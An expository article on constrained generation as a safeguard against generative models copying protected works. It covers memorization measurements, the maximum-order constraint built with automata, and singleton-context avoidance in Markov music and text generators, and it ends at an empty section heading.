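# Constrained generation as a safeguard against copying and style imitation of protected works

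## How trained generators copy, and what copyright protects

Constrained generation controls what a trained program writes or composes. The program learns from a corpus of existing texts or music, and a separate rule limits what it may produce. Such a rule can require a melody to end on a given note or a line of verse to keep its meter. It can also keep long fragments of the corpus out of the output, so researchers have proposed constrained generation as a safeguard against copying.

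Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging copyright infringement by generative AI. Most challenge the use of protected works in training, but a growing number claim that the output itself repeats a work, such as song lyrics.

### Choosing the next symbol

A sequence generator has a probability for every symbol (a note, a letter, a word) that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process from there. The probabilities come from the corpus.

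In a Markov model of order 1, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last symbol. *Avoiding Plagiarism in Markov Sequence Generation* (Papadopoulos, Roy and Pachet, 2014) illustrates this with a corpus of one word, ABRACADABRA. In that word, A is followed by B twice, C once and D once, so after an A the model writes B with probability 1/2 and C or D with probability 1/4 each. B always leads to R, and C, D and R always lead back to A. The model can write ABRADABRACA, which is not in the corpus, but never ABRACADABA, because no A comes straight after a B in the corpus.

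The context is the stretch of recent symbols that fixes the probabilities of the next one, and the Markov order is its length. At order 2, the same corpus leaves no choice. Only R follows AB, only A follows BR, only C follows RA, and so on. A model that starts with AB can only produce ABRACADABRA and then, because C follows RA, repeat from the C. Contexts that only one symbol ever follows in the corpus are called single-continuation contexts, and a generator that enters a chain of them copies the corpus.

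A low order makes recitation rarer without ruling it out. Starting from A, the order-1 model still has one chance in 64 of spelling the whole corpus. Papadopoulos and his co-authors measured the effect on an English translation of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, taking words as the symbols. They generated a few hundred sequences and noted the longest run each shared with the poem. The median was 2 words at orders 1 and 2, 9 at order 3, 45 at order 4 and 78 at order 5. The higher orders copy longer runs, but they also sound most like Pushkin. The order therefore limits how much context the model learns from, but not how much it can repeat.

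A variable-order model tries to have it both ways. It stores contexts of every length up to some maximum and, at each step, uses the longest one that matches the end of the sequence so far. If N(c, y) is the number of times symbol y follows context c in the corpus, the model picks y with probability

P(y | c) = N(c, y) / Σ N(c, y′),

where the sum runs over every symbol y′ that follows c. When the long context never occurred in the corpus, the model drops its oldest symbol and tries again, a move called backoff. Suppose that a sequence ends in D, A, C. ABRACADABRA has no such triple, so the model backs off to A, C and finds that A comes next.

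In *Exact Regular-Constrained Variable-Order Markov Generation via Sparse Context-State Belief Propagation*, Pachet (2026) recommends variable-order Markov models for musical styles that have only a few examples to learn from, and describes the shorter contexts as escape routes from literal copying. However, the plain model prefers the longest known context, which is also the most likely to have a single continuation, and it backs off to a shorter one only when it finds no match. It needs an additional policy to leave a long match that would lead to copying.

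Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, also write one symbol after another. Their symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their probabilities come from a large set of numerical weights instead of a table of counts. In Lemley and Cooper's example, a model given "The dog barked at the" may assign "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". A separate decoding rule then chooses the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities.

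### Memorization

Memorization is a model's capacity to reproduce parts of its training material. The model assigns unusually high probability to the sequences it has memorized. Since the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the gap between ordinary and memorized text grows rapidly with length. A model that gives each of fifty tokens a probability of 0.5 will produce the passage about once in 10^15 attempts, while one that gives each token 0.99 will produce it about three times in five.

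*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tests for memorization by giving a model the words that preceded a passage in its training data, decoding greedily, and checking whether the exact passage follows. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with that number, the number is extractable. By this test, GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, had memorized at least 1 percent of its training data. On a test set weighted toward repeated passages, lengthening the prompt from 50 to 450 tokens raised the share of passages the model completed from 33 to 65 percent.

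Averages like these don't show how uneven memorization is. Lemley and Cooper report that Llama 3.1 70B, a model anyone can download from Meta, generated a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short snippet of its opening. They tried the same procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. The model produced plausible prose and the names of characters that weren't in the prompt, but nothing close to Kadrey's text.

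Language models are most likely to memorize passages that are repeated in their training corpus. In a Markov model, each additional copy of a passage adds to the counts of its own continuations and no others. Training a language model has a similar effect, since it adjusts the weights to make the corpus more probable, and ten copies of a passage mean ten adjustments in its favor. But Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that a passage with ten copies in the corpus was generated about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one, and they did not explain why the increase was so much greater than tenfold.

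A model might reproduce frequently repeated text because it saw many copies, or because the text is simple enough for any good model to predict. To separate these causes, in *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages into training corpora and randomly assigned the number of copies, from none to 256. More copies produced stronger memorization. The same number of copies had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, and more effect on a model with eight billion weights than on one with one billion. With the number of copies held equal, the models memorized passages from popular books at most slightly better than passages from obscure ones.

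Partial overlap also seems to matter. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compares memorized sequences with others that the model learned in a similar way. In most of the datasets, the memorized sequences overlapped far more with the rest of the training data. In one group of mathematical texts, the median number of overlaps was about 4,700 for memorized sequences and 35 for the others. Models can still memorize rare sequences, however. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) identifies a separate class of sequences memorized by the Pythia models that occurred five times or fewer in training.

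A short match between texts doesn't prove copying, because short stretches of text are often guessable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had OLMo 2 32B complete Wikipedia passages from its training corpus and comparable passages it had never seen. When the missing ending was ten tokens long, the model got the unseen passages exactly right about 24 percent as often as the seen ones, even though it could not have memorized the unseen ones. A rule against copying therefore has to tolerate short overlaps, or it will also forbid ordinary phrases.

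Music generators also copy, though this has been measured less. *SSIMuse* (2025) cites early studies in which Music Transformer, a neural model that generates notes rather than sound, tended to repeat pieces from its corpus late in training. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) says that models that generate sound directly memorize more when their training set is smaller, and that few developers of these models measure memorization.

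### Constraining the output

Constrained generation leaves the trained model unchanged and uses a rule to decide which outputs may appear. The survey *Why Is Constrained Neural Language Generation Particularly Challenging?* defines a constraint as a testable condition on the output text, unlike a prompt, which is a condition on the input. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the usual procedure for language models. Before the model chooses each token, a checking program tries every possible next token at the end of the sequence so far and sets the probability of any token that would break the constraint to zero. The model then samples from the remaining tokens.

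For Markov models, the rule is often an automaton, a finite set of states and transitions that reads a sequence symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. *Attractive and Repulsive Pattern Control in Sequence Generation* (2026) points out that the automaton can be replaced without changing the model. Barbieri's doctoral thesis on generating text (2013) uses the headings "style without control" for Markov processes and "control without style" for constraints.

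Briot and Pachet (2017), in *Music Generation by Deep Learning*, thought that Markov models were easier to constrain than neural networks, because a programmer can attach constraints to a Markov model's internal structure but has no comparable place to do so in a neural network. Setting token probabilities to zero avoids part of that difficulty because it changes only the network's output. Both methods appeal to people because they apply before a text is finished. Most work on plagiarism tries to detect copies afterwards, whereas Papadopoulos, Pachet and Roy (2021), in *Generating non-plagiaristic Markov sequences with max order Sampling*, want a guarantee against copying before the text exists.

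Removing a work or its duplicates from the training data changes the probabilities a model learns. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model trained on a deduplicated corpus emitted about twenty times less training text than one trained on the corpus with duplicates. This approach requires another training run and produces a different model, while a rule on outputs can change from one request to the next.

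One drawback of leaving the model unchanged is that it retains everything it has memorized. A commercial service may withhold a passage that the underlying model could still produce.

### From verbatim copy to style

Copying comes in degrees. Suppose a story about a woman waiting for her brother begins: "The lighthouse keeper set the clock back an hour every night so that her brother's ship would never be late." A generator trained on that story might write any of the following.

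| Rung | Output | Longest run of words shared with the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbatim copy | The lighthouse keeper set the clock back an hour every night so that her brother's ship would never be late. | 20 |
| Near-copy | The lighthouse keeper put the clock back an hour each night so that her brother's boat would never be late. | 5 |
| Non-literal copy | Ines, alone with the lamp, made her clock run slow. Until it struck nine, nobody could call Tomas overdue, and Tomas was the only brother she had. | 1 |
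| Derivative work | Chaque nuit, la gardienne du phare retardait l'horloge d'une heure pour que le navire de son frère ne soit jamais en retard. | 0 |
| Style imitation | The piano tuner left one string flat in every house so that someone would always have to send for him. | 2 |

A verbatim copy matches the original symbol for symbol. The near-copy changes three words out of twenty, and any reader would still recognize the sentence. Non-literal copying takes characters, plot or structure (in music, the melody) without the exact words or notes. A derivative work is a new work based on an existing one. The example here is a translation, but a sequel in which the brother comes home would also count, as would an arrangement of a song for string quartet. The piano tuner example imitates only the style of the lighthouse sentence, describing a small deliberate fault and holding back its tender motive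 until the end.

The right-hand column does not fall steadily. The style imitation shares the phrase "so that" with the original, while the non-literal copy takes the keeper, her trick with the clock and her missing brother but shares no two consecutive words with the original.

Real systems produce looser forms of copying as well as verbatim copying. The *Sandman Slim* experiment yielded Kadrey's characters but not his sentences. In music, *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) treats imitating an artist and replicating a song as separate problems, and mentions anecdotal evidence that lists of descriptive tags drawn from public metadata can lead a generator to reproduce an artist's stylistic habits.

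Copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying ideas or facts. The copyright holder controls reproduction of the work and its adaptation into new works. This protection extends beyond exact wording. A US appeals court wrote in 1947, in a passage Lemley and Cooper quote, that infringement "is not confined to literal and exact repetition". The first four rungs can therefore all fall under the holder's control, depending on how much expression the generator took. A single borrowed premise, as in the third row of the table, may be only an idea, but copying a whole plot with its characters is harder to defend. Imitating only an author's style is generally allowed.

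A constraint on sequences only compares strings of symbols, so it cannot make any of these distinctions. A ban on shared runs of six words or more would block the first output in the table but not the second. A ban on runs of five or more would block both, along with many sentences that were not copied. This leaves open which of the other rungs, if any, such a rule can cover.

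## Forbidding copied fragments above a set length

A Markov model of any order can output its whole corpus, so the order doesn't limit how much the model can copy. Papadopoulos and colleagues trace this problem to a 1957 experiment in musical composition by Brooks, Hopkins and two co-authors, and in 2014 proposed a rule that limits copying directly.

The English *Eugene Onegin* on which they measured copying has 32,719 words, 6,919 of them different. Their full results for the longest copied run, in words, also show how much the sequences varied at each order:

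| Markov order | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 28 | 45 | 65 |
| 5 | 77 | 78 | 79 |
| 6 | 78 | 78 | 79 |

The values in the order-2 row look too low. An order-2 model only writes a word that followed the same two words somewhere in the corpus, so any output of three words or more contains a copied run of at least three words. In a later chapter, Papadopoulos and colleagues report copied runs of up to 22 words in 30-word sequences at order 2. The steep rise from order 3 to order 5 doesn't depend on that row.

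Even at order 1, one sample copies seven words in a row from the poem, "that rogue, backbiter, pantaloon, bribe-taker, glutton and". The rest of that sample is close to gibberish. An order-3 sample reads better but copies 20 words in a row.

### The maximum-order constraint

The maximum-order constraint separates the two lengths. The Markov order k still says how much context the model uses, and a second number, L, says how long a copied fragment has to be before the rule forbids it. Write the output as x₁ … xₙ, and let F(m) be the set of all runs of m symbols that occur in the corpus. The constraint then has two conditions:

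- xᵢ … xᵢ₊ₖ is in F(k + 1), for every i from 1 to n − k;
- xᵢ … xᵢ₊ₗ₋₁, a run of L symbols, is not in F(L), for every i from 1 to n − L + 1.

The first condition requires that the Markov model could have generated the sequence. The second forbids every fragment of length L found in the corpus. This also rules out longer copies, since they would contain a fragment of length L, so the longest possible copy is L − 1 symbols. The 2014 abstract loosely describes the constraint as excluding chunks "larger than" the maximum order, but the formal definition also excludes chunks of exactly that length.

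The two conditions are in tension. At every step, an order-k model completes a copied fragment of k + 1 symbols, so L must be at least k + 2. With order 3 and L = 4, for example, the model cannot generate more than three symbols.

The earlier example corpus, ABRACADABRA, with order 1 and L = 4, has eight four-letter windows. The first and last are both ABRA, so there are seven forbidden fragments: ABRA, BRAC, RACA, ACAD, CADA, ADAB and DABR.

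ABRADABRACA meets the first condition, since every pair of neighboring letters in it occurs in the corpus. It breaks the second because six of its eight four-letter windows also occur there: ABRA (twice), ADAB, DABR, BRAC and RACA. Only BRAD and RADA are new. RADADACAB passes. None of its windows (RADA, ADAD, DADA, ADAC, DACA and ACAB) occurs in the corpus. It copies ADA and ACA, but the limit allows three-letter fragments.

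A generator can't reliably produce such sequences just by checking each new letter against the list. Suppose it has written RADADACAB and needs two more letters. It can no longer finish the sequence because of the B. Only R can follow B, and the check allows it because the resulting window, CABR, is permitted. But only A can follow R, and that completes ABRA, which is forbidden.

The example also suggests how the constraint can limit variety. Apart from a few short strings such as BRABR, every sequence that passes is a continuous part of one pattern: BRA, then DA any number of times, then CA any number of times, then BR. Because the corpus has only eleven letters, long outputs that avoid copying are monotonous, consisting mostly of repeated DA followed by repeated CA.

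### Building the automaton

Papadopoulos and colleagues build a single automaton that accepts exactly the sequences that meet both conditions. Automata theory already has a general method for this, which is to build one automaton for everything the Markov model can generate, build another for each forbidden fragment that rejects any sequence containing it, and intersect them all. But each intersection can multiply the number of states. With N fragments and automata of size t, the computation can grow as t to the power N, and *Eugene Onegin* contains tens of thousands of fragments.

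The algorithm handles all the forbidden fragments together. It starts with an automaton for the Markov model and attaches a tree of the fragments to it. Each branch of the tree spells one fragment, and fragments that begin with the same letters share the start of their branches. ABRA, ACAD and ADAB, for instance, share only the first A. Each state in the tree represents the part of a forbidden fragment that the output has just spelled. The state at the end of a branch represents a completed fragment, so it is not an accepting state.

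The tree alone would miss fragments that overlap. In the paper's example, the forbidden fragments are ABCD and BCEF. After ABC, D would complete the first fragment, while E leaves that branch. If the automaton then returned to the root, it would accept F next, producing ABCEF, which contains BCEF. The algorithm therefore adds a link, labeled E, from the state ABC to the state BCE, where F is forbidden. In general, when a letter does not continue the current branch, the link leads to the longest ending of the output that is also the beginning of a forbidden fragment.

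Aho and Corasick published this way of linking branches in 1975 as a method for searching a text for many strings at once. It works with any alphabet. For example, *Flexible RNA design under structure and sequence constraints using formal languages* (2013) uses it to keep forbidden motifs out of RNA sequences.

Next, the algorithm adds the remaining letters that the Markov model allows at each state. Those letters lead back to the original Markov automaton, or to the first level of the tree if they begin a forbidden fragment. The algorithm deletes the states for completed fragments only after this step. If it deleted them sooner, it would treat the letters leading to them as missing transitions and add them back.

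For ABRACADABRA, nineteen states remain besides the starting state. This is the path of RADADACAB through them:

| Letter written | State reached | Forbidden next letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R | R | none |
| A | RA | none |
| D | AD | none |
| A | ADA | B |
| D | AD | none |
| A | ADA | B |
| C | AC | none |
| A | ACA | D |
| B | AB | none |

In the third row, the automaton follows a link. D does not continue the branch for RACA, but AD begins ADAB, so the automaton moves to that branch.

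For a fixed alphabet, the automaton's size and construction time grow linearly with the total length of the forbidden fragments. The tree has at most one transition for each letter of those fragments, the number of links grows in proportion to the tree, and the last step adds at most one transition per state for each symbol of the alphabet. For *Eugene Onegin*, with orders from 1 to 3 and L from 3 to 20, Papadopoulos and colleagues needed about 200 milliseconds to build the automaton and never more than 300.

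The automaton still contains dead ends such as the state ABR, from which the only possible letter is forbidden. Once the user fixes the output length, a constraint solver removes these dead ends by deleting, at each position, every symbol that cannot lead to a complete sequence. If the output must have eleven letters, for example, the solver deletes the B that led the generator above to a dead end. This takes time proportional to the output length times the number of transitions, and afterwards the generator never has to backtrack. Choosing among the remaining sequences with the right probabilities requires another method.

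The 2014 paper gave the algorithms only in outline. Aamir and Bodily published working code in *Implementation of an Anti-Plagiarism Constraint Model for Sequence Generation Systems* and checked it on small examples. With the training string KALIKIMAKA and L = 4, their automaton accepts the same strings as the plain Markov automaton, except those that contain four or more consecutive letters of the original. They did not repeat the measurements on *Eugene Onegin*. They wrote the code for Pop*, a program that composes songs and already uses automata to represent requirements such as rhyme. Since the intersection of two automata is another automaton, the program can impose a rhyme and a copying limit together.

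### How much the constraint rules out

Papadopoulos and colleagues measured how many sequences the constraint rules out by counting the 20-word sequences that an order-3 model of *Eugene Onegin* can generate with and without it. At L = 5, which forbids copying five words in a row, no sequence passes. An order-3 model copies four words at every step, so it would have to switch to a different passage of the poem at every word to satisfy the constraint.

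Twenty-nine sequences pass at L = 9, and their combined probability under the Markov model is about 10⁻²². A program that generated sequences at random and discarded the copies would need around 10²² attempts to find one that passes. Even for larger values of L, the authors report that less than 1 percent of the sequences remain.

These numbers are a good argument for the automaton, which finds the 29 sequences directly. They are weaker evidence for the quality of the sequences, because the unconstrained model would practically never have written any of them and the experiment did not test whether they read well.

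Much of the shortage comes from using a long context with a small corpus. Most three-word contexts in a single poem occur only once, so the model has few places where it can switch from one passage to another. A larger corpus would have more such places, but Briot, Hadjeres and Pachet (2017), in *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation*, warn that high-order Markov models need an "explosive" amount of training data.

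A shorter context also helps. With order 2 and L = 6, the model could write a whole paragraph, which includes the sentences "She was still helping the poor butterfly. Happy is he apparelled." The paragraph is made up of runs of words copied from Pushkin. Of these, 48.8 percent were five words long, the most the rule permits, 32.5 percent were four and 18.7 percent were three.

Generated melodies also tend to copy as much as the limit allows. Pachet reduced Bach's Prelude in C to its 592 pitches and generated 32-note melodies that had to end on C and could not repeat any five-note fragment of the piece. The automaton had 657 states. He sampled a hundred melodies at each maximum order from 1 to 6, and at every order the longest copied run averaged exactly four notes, which is the maximum possible, L − 1.

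The same experiment shows how L restricts the context. A model that always used the longest context found in its training data could not generate any valid melodies once its maximum order reached 3. Pachet's generator could switch to a shorter context when the longer one had no valid continuation. Although it could use contexts of up to six notes, it generated about 97 percent of its notes from contexts of two.

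### The Legrand lead sheets

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried the constraint on lead sheets, scores that give a melody with a chord label above it. They trained an order-2 model on songs by the French composer Michel Legrand. More than half of the lead sheet it generated copied a sequence by Legrand. They then generated another with L = 6, and no copied passage in it lasted two bars or more.

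This is one example of each kind, so it illustrates the constraint but doesn't measure its average effect. The two-bar figure also applies only to this lead sheet, because the constraint counts symbols. Five long notes can fill more than two bars, while five quick ones may take up less than one.

Pachet and Roy, in *Imitative Leadsheet Generation with User Constraints*, define the limit as a duration instead. Their example imitates the jazz pianist Bill Evans, using his songs in 3/4 time, and excludes any copied fragment longer than six beats, although the caption under the score gives the limit as four. A limit in beats better reflects how long a listener hears the borrowed music. It also allows more notes to be copied from a fast passage than from a slow one.

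### What the guarantee covers

The automaton rejects every output that contains a forbidden fragment. This guarantee is narrower than the word "plagiarism" in the title of the 2014 paper might suggest.

The constraint protects only the works that supply the forbidden fragments, normally those in the training corpus. A model trained on Legrand might arrive at eight bars of somebody else's tune, and the automaton would accept them. A list made from one English translation of *Eugene Onegin* would not protect a different translation. The algorithm takes any finite set of fragments, so an operator could add works that the model never learned from. But the operator would need a copy of each one, and no list will include every melody that a generator might reinvent.

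The guarantee also depends on what counts as a symbol. Suppose a corpus of songs includes "Frère Jacques", whose first four bars have fourteen notes. A generator writes the same fourteen pitches but makes every fourth note twice as long. If the symbols are pitches alone, the output copies fourteen symbols in a row. If each symbol combines a pitch with a duration, the longest run the output shares with those bars is three symbols, so it would pass at L = 4 even though most listeners would recognize the song.

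More detailed symbols make it easier for copied passages to escape the length limit. Pachet and Roy describe each note by its pitch, its position in the bar, its duration and the chord beneath it, so a copied phrase that starts one beat later or has different chords under it contains no copied symbols. Using pitch alone is stricter, but it also forbids passages that share a sequence of pitches with the corpus even if their rhythm is very different. Neither set of symbols catches a melody moved to another key. Text has similar gaps. The *Eugene Onegin* model treats the break between sentences as a symbol, so an extra full stop in the middle of a copied passage splits it into two shorter runs.

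The constraint also limits the length of each copied run but not the total amount copied. An output can copy L − 1 symbols, change the next one and resume the same passage, provided the Markov model allows the transitions. Pachet, who helped devise the constraint, calls it a safeguard against literal copying and adds that "it is not a complete policy or legal solution for style imitation".

### Choosing L

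For this model, L must be at least k + 2, and the *Eugene Onegin* counts show that the workable minimum may be much higher. With the automaton, a user can count exactly how many valid sequences remain at each value of L before generating anything.

Raising L lets the model use more of the style. Pachet varied L from 5 to 8 on the Bach Prelude, using the piece in all twelve keys as the corpus. The longest context the generator used was two notes at L = 5, three at L = 6 and 7, and four at L = 8. The longest copied run was always L − 1 notes. A user who wants one more note of context may therefore have to accept one or two more notes of copying.

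No single value of L separates fragments that recognizably belong to someone from those that don't. The three words "Call me Ishmael" identify *Moby-Dick*, but the six-word phrase "at the end of the day" doesn't identify any work. If both are in the corpus, forbidding the first requires an L of 3 or less, while permitting the second requires an L of at least 7. The same problem arises in music, where the famous opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony has four notes, fewer than an ordinary scale. The constraint treats all of these alike because it depends only on whether a fragment occurs in the corpus, not on how often it occurs or in how many different works.

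One solution is to forbid fragments of different lengths. As Papadopoulos and colleagues point out in their later chapter, the forbidden fragments can be any finite set. An operator could start with every eight-word fragment in the corpus, remove those that appear in many unrelated works, and add a few unmistakable short phrases. The automaton would enforce this set as strictly as before. However, someone has to decide which short phrases to add, and corpus counts can't settle that, because a phrase that occurs only once may be distinctive or merely unusual.

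A graded penalty avoids the sharp cutoff between L − 1 and L. In *Attractive and Repulsive Pattern Control in Sequence Generation*, the automaton gives each possible continuation a score R that rises with the amount of listed material in it, and the generator multiplies the continuation's probability by exp(βR). A negative β makes the listed patterns less likely, and longer patterns can carry a heavier penalty. But penalized patterns can still appear, so the user loses the guarantee that they won't. The experiments also addressed a different problem, which was to stop a generator from repeating its own earlier output. On two Bach pieces, with outputs of 4,096 notes, the penalty reduced the share of eight-note patterns that repeated earlier ones from 14.0 to 6.4 percent. The experiments did not measure whether it reduced copying from Bach.

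## Skipping contexts that allow only one continuation

The maximum-order constraint stops a copy when it reaches a set length. Singleton avoidance acts earlier, on contexts that lead to copying because they allow only one continuation. The generator skips such a context and uses a shorter one, which is more likely to allow more than one continuation.

Long contexts have a single continuation much more often than short contexts do. Pachet's model of the Bach Prelude in C has 25 contexts of one note, with 117 continuations, or nearly five each. With contexts of up to six notes, the model has 3,587 contexts and 5,246 continuations, or fewer than 1.5 each. Many of these contexts therefore have only one continuation.

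### The Continuator's rule

Pachet traces the idea to the Continuator, a program he built in the early 2000s to improvise with a musician. The musician plays a phrase, and the program continues it in the same style, using a variable-order model of its input. The basic procedure followed the longest match, even when that match had only one continuation. Skipping such matches is a refinement meant to keep the program from replaying phrases from its input.

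In Pachet's rule, the generator backs off to a shorter context when the current one has exactly one continuation, as well as when it has none. At order 1, it accepts any continuation, even if there is only one. Otherwise, a generator trained on ABRACADABRA could never get past a B, because only R follows B.

In a softer version, the generator sometimes accepts a lone continuation at the higher orders too. Pachet suggests a probability such as 1/(k + 1) at order k, which is 1/3 at order 2 and 1/10 at order 9. These chances add up as the generator backs off. If it starts at order K and finds a lone continuation at every order, it reaches order 1 with probability

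2/3 × 3/4 × … × K/(K + 1) = 2/(K + 1).

With a maximum order of 9, that is one time in five. The other four times, it accepts the only available continuation at some order on the way down and so writes the same symbol as the corpus. The softer rule therefore permits more copying as the maximum order rises.

Both versions count how many different continuations a context has, not how often it occurs. AB occurs twice in ABRACADABRA, but R follows it both times, so it is a single-continuation context. Both versions therefore treat a stock phrase that appears a thousand times with the same ending the same as a line that appears once.

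The rule also differs from the usual ways of choosing a context length, which aim at good prediction. Some of the methods Pachet reviews keep a longer context only if its continuations differ enough from those of the shorter one. A context that always leads to the same symbol can predict very well by that standard, but singleton avoidance rejects it, giving up some accuracy in imitating the corpus to make copying less likely.

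### A worked example

A plain order-2 generator that starts with AB always replays ABRACADABRA, because each of its seven contexts has only one continuation. A generator that always skips such contexts therefore chooses each letter from the previous letter alone. The table gives the probability of each letter needed for a full copy, both for this generator and for the softer version, which accepts a lone continuation at order 2 one time in three.

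| Written so far | Letter needed | Always skipping | Softer version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AB | R | 1 | 1 |
| ABR | A | 1 | 1 |
| ABRA | C | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| ABRAC | A | 1 | 1 |
| ABRACA | D | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| ABRACAD | A | 1 | 1 |
| ABRACADA | B | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| ABRACADAB | R | 1 | 1 |
| ABRACADABR | A | 1 | 1 |

The generator has a choice only after A, so it can depart from the copied word at only three places. The probability of a full copy is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/32. In the softer version, the generator accepts the only continuation of RA, which is C, with probability 1/3. Otherwise it falls back to A, after which C has probability 1/4. The probability of writing C after ABRA is therefore 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/2 for D and 2/3 for B, so the probability of a full copy is 1/2 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/6.

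Under the maximum-order constraint with L = 4, the probability is zero. ABR has no allowed continuation, so the generator would have to begin elsewhere. The skipping generator can always continue, but it copies ABRA every time because B and R each have only one continuation.

The probability of 1/32 is for a single attempt. In a hundred independent attempts, the chance of reproducing the whole word at least once is about 96 percent. A longer passage with more points of choice would be much less likely to be reproduced in full, but it would still be possible. Skipping therefore makes copying rarer but can't rule it out in a particular output, whereas the length limit guarantees a maximum.

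Skipping also has a drawback in this example. Every order-2 context has a single continuation, so the generator skips them all, and the order-2 model behaves exactly like an order-1 model.

### Copies that only one safeguard catches

Long copies can pass through contexts that have several continuations. Suppose a corpus contains many performances of the same chorus, a few of which depart from it at different points. At each of the next twenty notes, the usual note follows the context 99 times out of 100, and a different note follows once. Singleton avoidance never applies, because there are always two continuations, yet the generator plays all twenty notes of the chorus about 82 percent of the time. A length limit of L = 8 would stop the copy after seven notes.

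Copies can also get through at order 1, where the rule allows a single continuation because there is no shorter context to try. This may explain the run "backbiter, pantaloon, bribe-taker" that Papadopoulos and colleagues got from an order-1 model of *Eugene Onegin*. These words are rare and may each occur only once in the poem. If so, a generator that wrote "backbiter" would have to continue with "pantaloon" even with singleton avoidance.

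Singleton avoidance can also break up short runs that nobody would object to. In a collection of fairy tales, "once upon" may always lead to "a". Singleton avoidance rejects that context and uses "upon" alone, which might also lead to "the" or "his", so the generator may write "once upon his". A length limit of eight words would allow "once upon a". Skipping addresses one cause of copying, the lack of an alternative, even when the copied words are harmless, while a length limit restricts only how long the match is, whatever its cause.

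A generator can use both a length limit and the rule of skipping single-continuation contexts. The length limit sometimes forces the generator to back off to a shorter context. For instance, after RADA with L = 4, the only continuation of DA is B, which the limit forbids, so the generator backs off to A and can write C or D. Pachet's rule counts only continuations that the other constraints permit, so a context with three continuations in the corpus counts as having only one if the length limit excludes the other two.

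Pachet combined the safeguards in his experiment with the Bach Prelude in all twelve keys. Even with skipping, the longest copy was always as long as the limit allowed. He did not report a matching run without skipping, so we can't tell whether skipping made the longest copies less frequent. The additional keys may also have weakened the skipping rule, because a context with one continuation in the original key can gain others from the transposed versions, even though following any of those versions for long is still copying.

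### Borrowing at higher orders

Sakellariou, Tria and colleagues (2017) tested how copying changes with the model's order in *Maximum entropy models capture melodic styles*. Their main corpus, among several, was Bach's first violin Partita, reduced to a sequence of 1,910 pitches. The sequence has 33 different pitches, which can form 1,089 pairs and 35,937 groups of three. It is long enough to contain many of the pairs but only a small fraction of the groups of three, so a model with long contexts has little to learn from except individual passages.

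They compared a fixed-order Markov model with a variable-order one that used the longest context with more than about three different continuations. This rule is stricter than skipping only contexts with a single continuation, although they too attribute it to the Continuator. Their own proposal was a maximum entropy model, which learns how often each pair of pitches occurs at each distance up to a chosen maximum and is otherwise as random as possible.

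For each model, Sakellariou and colleagues generated 100 sequences of 5,000 notes and averaged the length of the longest run that each shared with the Partita. In the fixed-order model, this length grew very fast with the order, ending in what they call "total plagiarism". In the variable-order model, it soon leveled off as the maximum order increased, because the model never used the longer contexts, which had too few continuations. In the maximum entropy model, it grew roughly in proportion to the maximum distance between paired notes.

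They write that the variable-order rule makes plagiarism "exponentially unlikely", since the generator has at least four options at every note and the probabilities multiply. This holds if the options are reasonably balanced, but a long copy can still be likely if one continuation is far more common than the others, as in the chorus example.

Keeping the longest run short is also easy if the output need not resemble Bach, so they made a second comparison that included similarity. They first converted the melodies to intervals between notes, so that a copy in another key would still count. A compression program then divided each generated melody into pieces found in the Partita. The average length of the pieces measured borrowing, and the number of bits needed to encode the melody this way measured similarity, with fewer bits meaning a closer resemblance. Other works by Bach served as a reference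 for how much two works by the same composer normally share.

Whenever the output of either Markov model closely resembled the Partita, it also borrowed long passages. Only the maximum entropy model came close to the other Bach works in both resemblance and borrowing. The results were similar for Beethoven, Schumann, Chopin and Liszt. Backing off limited the length of the longest copied passage, but the variable-order output most like Bach still consisted largely of borrowed material.

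Longer borrowed pieces also take fewer bits to encode, so the measures of borrowing and similarity are not independent, and some of the trade-off between them is built into the method. Still, the reference works show that a real piece can score well on both. The experiment also provides little evidence of how well the original singleton rule would work. That rule skips only contexts with one continuation, while the tested model also rejected those with two or three, so the longest copies under the original rule would probably be longer.

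### The changed probabilities

Skipping changes the model as well as its output. After RA, the plain order-2 model of ABRACADABRA gives C probability 1. With skipping, the probabilities are 1/2 for B, 1/4 for C and 1/4 for D. In the softer version, they are 1/3 for B, 1/2 for C and 1/6 for D. Anyone who claims that a generator samples with the correct probabilities has to specify which of these models they mean.

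Pachet gives two ways to do so. When the decision to skip depends only on the current context, the new probabilities can replace the old ones, leaving the generator with an ordinary model with fixed probabilities. This also works for the softer version, even though it involves a random choice, because 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 already average over that choice.

The other way is needed when the decision depends on something the context does not record. Suppose the rule allows up to three lone continuations in a row and then forces the generator to back off. The probabilities for a given context can then depend on how many lone continuations came just before it. The model's state must therefore include a counter as well as the context, and because the counter runs from 0 to 3, there may be up to four times as many states.

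If the programmer does neither, the generator can still produce sequences that satisfy a length limit, but Pachet would describe it only as a step-by-step procedure. The generator does not sample from the original model restricted to permitted sequences. Belief propagation, his method for calculating how much probability remains after each possible choice, is exact only for the probabilities it receives. If it receives the original probabilities and the generator then skips contexts, the sequences will not follow the distribution it calculated.

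## Sampling correctly when copying is forbidden

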